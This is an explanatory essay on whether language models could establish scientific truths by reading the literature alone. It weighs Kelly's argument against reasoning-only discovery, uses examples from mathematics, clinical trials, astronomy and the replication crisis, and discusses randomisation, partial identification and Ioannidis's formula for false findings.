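# Whether language models could establish scientific truth by reading the literature, and what experiment adds

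## The argument that reading cannot replace experiment

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text, and its information about the world comes mainly from what people have written, including much of the scientific literature and the data reported in it. Some people expect that a sufficiently capable successor to today's models could work out how cells age or how to build a fusion reactor by reading all of that literature and thinking for long enough. Others hold that only measurement settles claims about the physical world, and that published papers are a poor substitute. They point to the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings fail when other scientists retest them with new data. The disagreement is older than LLMs, and the answer affects how much AI could speed up medicine and engineering.

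The technology writer Kevin Kelly put the sceptical case in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium dated 29 September 2008. He was criticising the idea of the singularity, in which a machine smarter than people designs still smarter machines, and technical problems are then solved very quickly. Kelly quoted one version in which a new AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to a dozen peptide-synthesis labs, and two days later has proteins that assemble themselves into a nanodevice. "Thinkism" is his word for the underlying belief that enough intelligence is all it takes to solve a problem. The scenario includes laboratories, but it assumes that the first design works, so nobody has to find out why a design failed.

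Kelly wrote that no intelligence could figure out how the human body works, or how its cells age, by reading all the literature and thinking about it. He also wrote that no AI could think about every past fission experiment and have working fusion in a day, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The obstacles differ somewhat. For ageing, Kelly thought that there was too little data and that experiments on living things run at the pace of a cell's metabolism. For particles, people have to build a very large machine before they can observe anything.

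In the Technium essay, Kelly predicted that AI would speed up discovery and raise questions that no human would have asked. But he argued that an intelligence that runs no experiments and builds no prototypes would have "thoughts but not results". When he restated the case in 2017, he added that experiments return contradictory data, which call for further experiments, and that simulation does not remove this need. A simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and somebody must then check it against the real thing at the real thing's speed. He also acknowledged that he could be wrong. Both essays argue by example. Kelly measured nothing and did not try to estimate how much undiscovered knowledge the existing papers might hold.

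### The premises

Kelly never listed his premises, so some reconstruction is necessary. In what follows an *empirical claim* is a claim about how the world is, which observation could show to be false. An *observation* is any measurement of the world, whether or not the measurer changed anything first, and an *experiment* is an observation made after deliberately setting or changing the conditions. To *establish* a claim is to give enough evidence for it that competent people may rely on it. The argument then runs:

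1. Only observations whose outcome depends on whether an empirical claim is true can establish that claim.
2. For many open questions the literature lacks such observations, because nobody made them, nobody published them, or their authors misreported them.
3. Reasoning draws out what observations imply, but it adds no observations.

So reading and reasoning cannot settle those questions.

4. Getting the missing observations takes time that faster thinking does not remove.

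So fast thinking alone does not give fast science.

In premise 1, "depends on" means that the observation would have been different if the claim were false. Suppose a paper reports that forty patients took a drug and recovered. If they would have recovered anyway, their recovery is not evidence that the drug works, however carefully someone reads the paper. A comparison with similar patients who did not take the drug might provide that evidence. The observation can also be of something other than what the claim describes. People rely on astronomers' dates for the next century's eclipses, which nobody has seen, because the recorded positions of the sun and moon would have been different if the laws used to calculate those dates were badly wrong.

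Whether premise 2 is true is a factual question, and the answer surely varies by field. The gaps it covers also need different remedies. If nobody has made a measurement, somebody has to make it. If a laboratory made the measurement but didn't publish it, the reader only lacks access and might get the result by emailing the laboratory. If the authors misreported it, a careful reader could sometimes detect the error from inconsistencies within or between papers, but that does not recover the correct value.

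Premise 3 sounds like a truism, and most people on the other side would probably accept it. They disagree about how much can still be learned from existing data. If scientists have already drawn most of the useful conclusions, there is little left for a machine reader to do. But someone who thinks that millions of papers hold a great many unnoticed implications can accept that reasoning adds no observations and still expect an enormous amount from it. The claim about time has a similar weakness, since a better thinker might choose experiments so well that it needs fewer of them.

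### A strong and a moderate reading

Kelly's writing contains a strong and a moderate version of the argument. In the strong version, reading text can never produce new empirical knowledge. His remark that physicists without a collider "will know nothing new" comes close to this. In the moderate version, reading can produce hypotheses and estimates of how likely they are, sometimes very good ones, but many questions still need new data. His complaint that there is not enough proper data to come close to solving death fits the moderate version.

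The numbered premises support only the moderate reading, since they concern *many* open questions, not all. To establish the strong reading, a sceptic would have to show that the literature never contains enough to answer an open question. Eclipse predictions count against that, because an astronomer who calculates a previously unknown eclipse from existing data learns something new and reliable about the world without making another observation. The sceptic can reply that the date isn't new because it was implicit in the old data. But if "new" means "not implied by anything already observed", the strong reading is true by definition and no longer helps us work out what an AI could discover.

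The moderate interpretation is much harder to refute, but it is also vaguer. It could be true whether reading the literature settles one open question in a hundred or half of them. Only evidence about particular fields and particular systems can show which is closer to the truth.

### Where a language model's information comes from

Developers train a language model on a very large collection of text, including web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model predicts sentences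 about boiling water better if its parameters somehow encode water's boiling point. Facts and patterns of reasoning therefore end up in the parameters as a by-product of prediction.

When a language model reads about the temperature of water, it relies on a measurement someone recorded long ago, without anyone taking a new one. If the papers on a drug all err in the same direction, a model that predicts those papers well will tend to repeat the error unless other text gives reason to doubt them.

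In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, OpenAI credited advances in this method when an experimental model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without internet or tools. Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond imitating its sources, but only if there is a way to score its attempts. A computer program can be scored by running it. A long written proof may need a human grader, and the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that anyone could hire enough of them. Scoring an answer to whether a compound extends the life of mice requires an experiment on mice.

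An LLM can also read papers that a user supplies or a search finds, so it isn't limited to what it learned in training. Scientific American called LLMs unrivalled at searching and synthesising the literature on any mathematical topic, but added that their help with proofs often had gaps that took an expert to find. Developers can also connect a model to instruments or laboratory robots. A model that runs an assay through a robot is doing an experiment, so Kelly's argument, which applies to systems that only read and think, is no objection to it.

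### Proposing and establishing

A model that had read everything published on Parkinson's disease might propose that an old blood-pressure drug slows the disease, and give a mechanism, forty supporting papers and a probability of 70%. That proposal could be very valuable to a research group with three hundred candidate drugs and money for only two trials. But doctors could not yet prescribe the drug on that basis. To establish that it works, researchers would typically give it to some patients and not to others, chosen at random, and see whether the groups fare differently.

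A claim can be established without being certain, and scientists sometimes have to give up claims that they had good reason to rely on. How much evidence is enough also depends on how the claim will be used. A 70% probability is ample for choosing the next experiment but weak grounds for treating a million patients. So a well-founded probability drawn from text can be worth acting on even if it doesn't settle the question. How useful it is depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its predictions are right. Checking calibration also requires observations, because someone has to know whether the predictions were right.

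Establishing a scientific truth does not depend on who does the work. If the deciding observations are already scattered across papers that nobody had read together, an LLM that assembles them correctly has established something. A scientist has not if the experiment would have come out the same whether or not the hypothesis was true. The difficulty for a machine that only reads is underdetermination, which means that the available evidence fits more than one incompatible hypothesis. For example, the published records might be explained equally well by a blood-pressure drug protecting the brain or by people who take it seeing their doctors more often. A good reasoner can lay out both explanations and describe the measurement that would separate them, but somebody still has to take that measurement.

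### Why mathematics is different

Each step of a mathematical proof follows by accepted rules from the axioms or from earlier steps, so a reader who can check every step needs no laboratory. Because a theorem is not an empirical claim, Premise 1 does not apply to it. Someone who doubts that AI can establish biological truths by reading can therefore consistently expect it to do very well in mathematics.

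Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by an unreleased internal model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of famous conjectures. If the results hold up, a machine has reached new knowledge without measuring anything.

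Many of the 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions and steps so exactly that a computer can check them. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) explains that the check tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules. It does not show that a result is new or important, and a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. But it is fast. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?* gives OpenAI's figures for an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion: about 88 hours of work by the model, then 17 hours of formalisation and verification. Few experiments on living organisms could be done in 17 hours.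 However, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations cannot show how closely water in a pipe follows them, which people found out by measuring water.

*OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results in the October release have a Lean version, by the repository's own count. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors, and the first came to light within a day. On 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised fourteen more. The three withdrawn manuscripts came from a cluster without Lean proofs, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026).

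The unformalised results can only be tested the traditional way, by experts reading the proofs and looking for errors. This is slow, especially when a manuscript is hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who could make no sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, thought seven were relevant and found only one formally verified. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, an early report in International Business Times Australia, listed several prominent claims that mathematicians had not confirmed, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture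 in computer science and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Readers would learn a good deal about the model from those failures, but the failures have no bearing on whether a given proof is valid. Failed attempts do matter when judging an experiment, because one striking result out of twenty attempts may well be due to chance, and a reader who sees only that result cannot tell whether it is.

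The release also includes an empirical claim. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can replicate the results. Anyone with the files can rerun a Lean proof, but they would need to run the model and observe it to learn how it produced the proof.

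## What an experiment adds to reasoning and testimony

Premise 1 requires observations that depend on whether the claim is true, and records of what people happened to do often don't meet that requirement. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 people with the same illness. Half of them took a certain drug, and 70% of those people recovered, compared with 50% of those who didn't take it. The drug may work, but the records could look the same even if it did nothing. The people who took it may have been younger or less ill to begin with, or the doctors who prescribe it may also look after their patients better. Or some patients may have stopped taking it because they were getting worse, so that the illness affected who took the drug and not the other way round.

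### Intervention, control and randomisation

An experimenter removes these rival explanations one at a time. The experimenter first intervenes by deciding who takes the drug, instead of leaving the choice to the patient. If the experimenter decides before anyone knows how the illness will go, getting worse cannot be the reason a patient is in the untreated group.

Besides intervening, the researcher needs a control group of similar patients who get the same care at the same time but not the drug, because patients who recover on the drug might have recovered anyway. Last year's patients would be a poor substitute, because nursing or diagnosis may have changed since. The control group usually gets a placebo, an inert pill that looks like the drug. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, so their hopes for it cannot affect one group more than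 the other.

The researcher must also decide who goes into which group. If doctors choose, they may give the drug to the patients they think will benefit. The researcher could match the groups for age and severity, but only for characteristics that someone has thought to measure. Randomisation avoids both problems because a coin toss is unrelated to a patient's age, genes or anything else, including causes of recovery that nobody has discovered. The two groups will still differ somewhat by chance, but these differences tend to get smaller as the trial gets bigger, and statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be.

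The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reprints, as an exercise, data from an Indonesian trial of vitamin A. The data show how misleading a comparison without randomisation can be. The investigators assigned 12,094 children to receive a supplement, but 2,419 of them never got it. Of the 9,675 who did, 12 died, or 0.12%. Of the 2,419 who didn't, 34 died, or 1.4%. Someone who had only those figures might conclude that vitamin A prevents nine deaths in ten. But only 0.64% died in a control group of 11,588 children who got no supplement. The children who missed their supplement died at more than twice that rate, although neither group had received any, so they must have differed in some other way. Some may have been too ill to take it, for example. The fair comparison is between everyone assigned to the supplement and everyone assigned to the control group, which gives death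 rates of 0.38% and 0.64%, a reduction of about 40%.

Not every experiment needs all three steps. A physicist who switches a magnet on and off while watching a beam of electrons hardly needs to randomise, because the beam, unlike a patient, stays much the same from one minute to the next. The philosopher Deborah Mayo wrote in *Philosophy of Scientific Experiment* (2023) that experiment is always local, meaning that the experimenter has to ask which alternatives could undermine this particular inference and deal with those.

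### What the records leave open

Manski introduced a method in 1990 for calculating exactly how much we can learn from the hospital's records if we assume nothing about who chose the drug, and he sets it out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). Each patient has two possible outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and the records contain only one of them.

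Suppose all 1,000 people had taken the drug. Of the 500 who did take it, 350 would still have recovered. Anywhere from 0 to 500 of the others could have recovered, so the total would be between 350 and 850. If nobody had taken the drug, 250 of the 500 who didn't take it would still have recovered, along with anywhere from 0 to 500 of the others, so the total would be between 250 and 750. The drug's effect is the first total minus the second, which is at worst 350 − 750 = −400 recoveries and at best 850 − 250 = +600. The effect on the recovery rate is therefore between −40 and +60 percentage points.

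In general, let *p* be the share of people who took the drug, *r*₁ the recovery rate among them and *r*₀ the rate among the rest. Then:

- lowest possible effect = −*p*(1 − *r*₁) − (1 − *p*)*r*₀
- highest possible effect = *p r*₁ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₀)

The highest and lowest possible effects are always 100 percentage points apart. Without any records, the effect could be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, so the records halve the range. But the range always includes zero, so the data alone can never show whether a treatment helps or harms, as both *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) and *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) point out.

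Both ends of the interval fit the records, even if they seem far-fetched. The effect is −40 points if every taker would have recovered without the drug and no non-taker would have recovered with it. A million records with the same percentages would give the same interval. Manski distinguishes this uncertainty from statistical uncertainty, which comes from having a small sample and shrinks as the sample grows. More detailed records don't narrow the interval by themselves either. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) applies the same formulas to patients with the same recorded characteristics, and within each group the interval is still 100 points wide.

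A reader can narrow the interval only by adding assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting what each assumption contributes, and for the hospital example the calculation gives:

| Assumption | Effect on the recovery rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −40 to +60 |
| The drug harms nobody | 0 to +60 |
| With or without the drug, takers would on average do at least as well as non-takers | −40 to +20 |
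| With or without the drug, takers and non-takers would on average do equally well | +20 |

The data are identical in every row, so the extra precision comes entirely from the assumptions. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. Assumptions can still be worth making. In one of his examples, three clinicians' records separately put a survival probability between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If their patients had the same chance of surviving, that chance must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. Someone who knows a great deal of medicine may have good grounds for an assumption like that, but the grounds will be other observations, such as evidence on how patients end up with one clinician and not another. If those observations don't exist, thinking harder about the survival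 records won't supply them.

Now suppose researchers run a trial with 1,000 people in each group and find the same recovery rates, 70% and 50%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the difference would vary from trial to trial, is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, so the estimate is 20 points, plus or minus about 4. Chance is now the main source of uncertainty, and the margin would halve with 4,000 people per group.

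The trial still relies on assumptions, including that people take what they are assigned and that somebody records every outcome. If the researchers lost touch with a tenth of each group, the worst case would add 10 points of uncertainty in each direction. Randomisation also provides no information about people unlike those in the trial. Manski notes that ideal experiments have a clear advantage in internal validity (credibility about the people studied) but no inherent advantage in external validity (credibility about anyone else).

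### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

By the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had many ventricular premature beats, which are extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that they would also prevent deaths, and doctors prescribed them widely. The editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, though not all for this purpose.

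The reasoning had a gap, because the extra beats might have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, or the drugs might have had some other effect on the heart. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the trial's sponsoring institute, states that nobody knew whether suppressing the beats prolonged life. So the institute paid for a double-blind test. Doctors at 27 centres began randomising patients in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry.

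The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 of them to see whether the extra beats went away. They did in 1,727 patients, and the investigators randomised only those patients to a drug or a placebo. This design favoured the hypothesis, because a drug had already suppressed the extra beats in everyone in the comparison.

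After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking placebo (3.0%), a ratio of 2.5 with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.5. There were 33 arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. In the final analysis, which Journal Watch summarised, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died. Three patients on the drugs and five on placebo died of causes unrelated to the heart, as one would expect if the groups were otherwise alike.

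I don't see how even a very good, sceptical reader could have concluded before the trial that the two drugs more than doubled the death rate in these patients. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, wrote that earlier pharmaceutical records covered more than 3,000 patients on the drugs and gave no indication of such a serious effect. However, *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to worse heart rhythms, particularly in people with heart disease, and the official labelling of both drugs mentioned the risk. A sceptical reader in 1987 could therefore have concluded that the benefit was unproven and that harm was possible.

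 The direct evidence for that came from the comparison with placebo.

Pratt and Moye also observed that arrhythmia killed unusually few of the placebo patients, about as few as in earlier trials of survivors with no arrhythmia. If the investigators had given everyone a drug and had no placebo group, they would have had to compare the deaths with the higher rate they expected for such patients, and the drugs would have looked much less dangerous.

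In 1989 the investigators did not know why the drugs killed people, or whether the finding applied to other kinds of patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the finding too far, to forms of heart disease that the trial did not include. A third drug, moricizine, showed no significant excess of deaths in 1989, and the investigators continued testing it until August 1991, when they stopped because of excess deaths. A single famous reversal is not enough to estimate how often plausible medical reasoning fails, but it does show that a treatment can be lethal even when it has a plausible mechanism, a measured effect on a risk factor and wide acceptance among doctors.

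### Neptune and Vulcan

Sometimes reasoning of this kind succeeds. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was drifting from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravitation. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and calculated the planet's position from the drift. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope at the position Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune within one degree of it.

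Mercury's orbit also didn't quite fit Newton's law. Its closest point to the Sun was moving round faster than the law predicted, by a small fraction of a degree per century. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that one or more unknown bodies inside Mercury's orbit were responsible. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then reported that he had seen a small dark disc cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him, and calculated an orbit for the supposed planet, which became known as Vulcan. Another astronomer, Emmanuel Liais, had been watching the Sun from Brazil at the time and had seen nothing. Two observers reported seeing Vulcan during the eclipse of 1878, but their positions didn't agree, and later searches found no planet. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the discrepancy without an extra planet.

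Le Verrier competently used the same kind of inference to propose both Neptune and Vulcan. Anyone judging the Vulcan proposal by the success of Neptune would have given it good odds. But the existing measurements of Mercury also fitted a ring of small bodies, a flattened Sun or a slightly different law of gravity. A good theorist could list these possibilities, but people had to look for the planet to find out whether it existed.

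### Observation without experiment

Galle's observation of Neptune was not an experiment, because he changed nothing about the planet. Astronomers generally cannot move planets or assign stars to a control group. If only experiments could establish empirical claims, we would have to reject most of astronomy and much of geology. This objection refutes the slogan that science rests on experiment, but it does not refute premise 1, which refers to observations.

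Astronomers can often rule out rival explanations without manipulating what they observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes scientists who claimed to have detected electric discharges in Saturn's rings. Both Voyager spacecraft had recorded the signals, and the scientists argued that faulty data transmission, lightning, dust and interactions with Saturn's surroundings could not have produced them.

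Occasionally somebody has already randomised people for another reason. During the Vietnam War the United States drafted men by lottery. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes studies which found that men with low lottery numbers, who were more likely to serve, later had higher death rates and lower earnings. Because the numbers were random, earlier differences in health or ambition were an unlikely explanation, and the researchers attributed the results to military service. Geneticists use inherited variants in a similar way, since which variant a child gets from a parent is nearly random.

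Such natural experiments work only if the lottery affects the outcome through the treatment alone. A man with a low number, for instance, might have stayed at university to avoid the draft, and that could have changed his earnings too. The data generally can't show whether this assumption holds. An experimenter can often design the experiment so that it does, and doesn't have to wait for a government or an accident of heredity to provide a suitable comparison.

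### Theory, instruments and the experimenters' regress

Another objection is that observations need interpretation. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that nobody can test a physical hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and other laws, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is wrong. W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Le Verrier kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, which was right for Uranus but wrong for Mercury.

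Conclusions always come from data plus assumptions, a point Manski says econometricians find so obvious that they rarely discuss it. Experiment therefore can't replace reasoning. But it still has an advantage over reasoning alone, because people can separately test many of the assumptions it requires, and some results depend on very few. To conclude from the arrhythmia trial that encainide and flecainide raised the death rate in its patients, we need to assume little more than that the randomisation was fair and that the doctors counted the deaths correctly.

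The sociologist Harry Collins found a harder case in the search for gravitational waves. In 1969, Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. They could not tell whether their detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. Godin and Gingras, summarizing his thesis in a 2002 paper, write that scientists have no formal criterion, independent of the experiment's outcome, for deciding whether the apparatus works. Collins concluded that the facts themselves cannot settle such a controversy.

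Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replied that Weber's critics did have independent reasons. They fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and showed that the detectors could pick them up. Weber's preferred method of analysis was worse at finding these pulses. He answered that real waves might look different, so some critics tried his method on their own data and still found nothing. Weber had also made a programming error, and a mix-up over time zones once led him to report matching signals from two laboratories whose records were more than four hours apart.

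The physicists had good reasons for their conclusion, even though Collins was right that no rule forced anyone to accept the test pulses. He could still say that the pulses were only a stand-in for real waves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes calibration and similar checks as grounds for belief that fall short of a guarantee, and adds that experimenters who used them have sometimes been wrong. One of these checks is to look for an effect that should be there. Chemists who could not get a pure sample of a substance would measure it in an oil or a solution, and if the oil's known spectrum showed up, they had more reason to trust the rest of the reading.

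Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that intervention also gives people reason to believe that things such as electrons exist. For him, the best reason to believe in electrons was that people can reliably use them as tools to investigate something else. For example, physicists looking for free quarks needed to change the electric charge on a tiny ball of niobium, and did so by spraying it with electrons or positrons. A theory of electrons might fit all the existing readings and still be wrong, but it is much harder to understand how engineers could keep building machines that work by manipulating electrons if electrons did not exist. Hacking's argument covers only what people can manipulate, so he was doubtful about distant objects such as black holes.

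### Testimony and tacit knowledge

Scientists do very few of the experiments they rely on. *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, discusses a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done, or even checked, all of the work, so each had to trust the others. A cardiologist who stopped prescribing flecainide in 1989 had probably not taken part in the trial and knew about the deaths from a report. If that report was good enough evidence for the cardiologist, it is hard to see why it could not be equally good evidence for an LLM.

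So premise 1 can require only that somebody has made the deciding observations and that the report of them is trustworthy. Millions of readers can learn a trial's result from testimony, but nobody in 1986 could have learned from it how many patients would die in a trial that had not begun. Readers also need grounds for trusting a report. Hardwig's physicists knew something about their colleagues' training and reputations, and they could ask questions or repeat a measurement. A system that only reads has to judge a report from its text and from whatever else people have written about it.

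Some of what experimenters know is never written down. In the early 1970s Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser. Published descriptions were available, but Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he studied had built a working laser from written information alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, through visits, telephone calls or a move between laboratories, and even that was not always enough. The builders were not necessarily hiding anything. The length of one electrical lead was important, for example, but a builder could get it right by copying a working laser without realising that it mattered. Collins called such skills and unstated details tacit knowledge, a term he took from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi.

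The laser study is evidence about making a device, and one can know that a laser works without being able to build one. Tacit knowledge can also be written down. Once somebody realises that the lead has to be short, they can say so in print, and laboratories can now publish videos and detailed protocols that the laser builders didn't have. But someone usually finds out which details matter by trying to build the thing and failing. Until then, a scientist who follows a published method and can't reproduce the result may not know whether the original claim was false or the paper left out something essential. Someone who has only read the original paper and the report of the failed attempt is even less able to tell.

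## How reliable the published record is

Sceptics usually cite the replication crisis to support premise 2, the claim that the literature lacks many of the observations needed to settle scientific questions. The crisis began in the early 2010s, when psychologists and drug companies had trouble repeating published studies. How much it counts against a machine that only reads depends partly on whether a careful reader can notice the errors in published studies.

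### How false findings get into print

Researchers in psychology and biomedicine usually use a significance test to decide whether they have found an effect. They calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed. If this probability, the *p*-value, is below 5%, they call the result statistically significant. So even if a drug does nothing, about one in twenty well-run trials of it will give a significant result.

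A study's power is its chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real. Small studies of small effects have low power, so they usually miss the effect, and when they do detect it, they exaggerate it. Suppose a treatment raises test scores by 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary), and researchers test it on 20 people, with another 20 as controls. With groups that small, the difference has to be about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, so any team that finds a significant benefit will report at least twice the real effect, even if the researchers are honest.

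Researchers also choose which participants to exclude, which outcomes to report and when to stop collecting data. Someone who tests a useless drug on five unrelated outcomes has a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn demonstrated the problem in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They randomly assigned students to listen to different songs and made a few such choices in the analysis. Their statistically significant result was that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people almost a year and a half younger.

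Positive results are also published more often than null or negative ones, a tendency called publication bias. Turner and colleagues measured it in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) by comparing journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration, which held the results of 74 trials. The agency's reviewers considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. In the journals, 48 of 51 trials therefore appeared favourable, although the reviewers considered only about half of all the trials positive. In this case, correcting the record didn't require another experiment, because the missing results were in the agency's files.

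Fraud is harder to count. When Fanelli pooled surveys of scientists in 2009, about 2% admitted having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, and others presumably didn't admit it. Fraud can also be hard to see in a paper. The anaesthetist John Carlisle examined 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, and reported in 2021 that he had found false data in 2% of those for which he had only the manuscript and 44% of those for which he also had a spreadsheet of individual patients. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because he was more likely to ask for a spreadsheet if he already had doubts, but copied rows of patients are visible in a spreadsheet and not in a table of averages.

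### Ioannidis's formula

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed how these factors combine. Let *R* be the number of true hypotheses that a field tests divided by the number of false ones, α the significance threshold, and 1 − β the power. The share of significant findings that are true, which he called the positive predictive value (PPV), is:

PPV = (1 − β)*R* / [(1 − β)*R* + α]

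Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With a power of 0.5, they detect 50 of the true ones. At a 5% significance threshold, 45 of the 900 false ones also give significant results. So only 50 of the 95 positive findings, or 53%, are true, even though every study was done properly.

Ioannidis then added bias, *u*, which is the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway. In the example there should be 905 negative results, from 50 true hypotheses that the studies missed and 855 false ones. If *u* is 0.2, a fifth of each group turns positive, which adds 10 true findings and 171 false ones. Now only 60 of 276 positive findings are true, or 22%. The general formula is:

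PPV = (1 − β + *u*β)*R* / [(1 − β + *u*β)*R* + α + *u*(1 − α)]

Suppose a second team repeats every positive study once, with a power of 0.9 and no bias. It confirms nine-tenths of the true findings and a twentieth of the false ones:

| Positive findings | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First studies, no bias | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| First studies, *u* = 0.2 | 60 | 216 | 22% |
| Confirmed by one replication, no bias in the first studies | 45 | 2.25 | 95% |
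| Confirmed by one replication, *u* = 0.2 in the first studies | 54 | 10.8 | 83% |

One good replication makes a finding much more likely to be true, even in a badly biased field. The table also implies that in the unbiased field only about 47 of the 95 findings pass the second test, and that five of those that fail are true. A replication rate near 50% therefore need not mean that anyone behaved badly, because honest scientists who test unlikely hypotheses with small studies would get the same rate.

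The results depend heavily on *R*. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, 91% of the positive findings would be true without bias and 71% with it. As an example of a very low *R*, Ioannidis imagined searching 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. A variant that just reached the 5% threshold would have about a 0.1% chance of being one of the ten. Geneticists now use a threshold of 5 in 100 million for such searches, so hardly any irrelevant variant would pass by chance.

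Ioannidis chose values of *R*, power and bias that seemed to him typical of various kinds of research, rather than counting false papers. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, called his proof somewhat circular because the only kinds of study that came out more likely true than false were those to which he had assigned at least even odds at the start. They also objected to the bias term, *u*, which limits what a study can show, however large the study is. In the worked example with *u* = 0.2, even a study with perfect power and no chance errors would have a PPV of only *R*/(*R* + *u*), or 36%.

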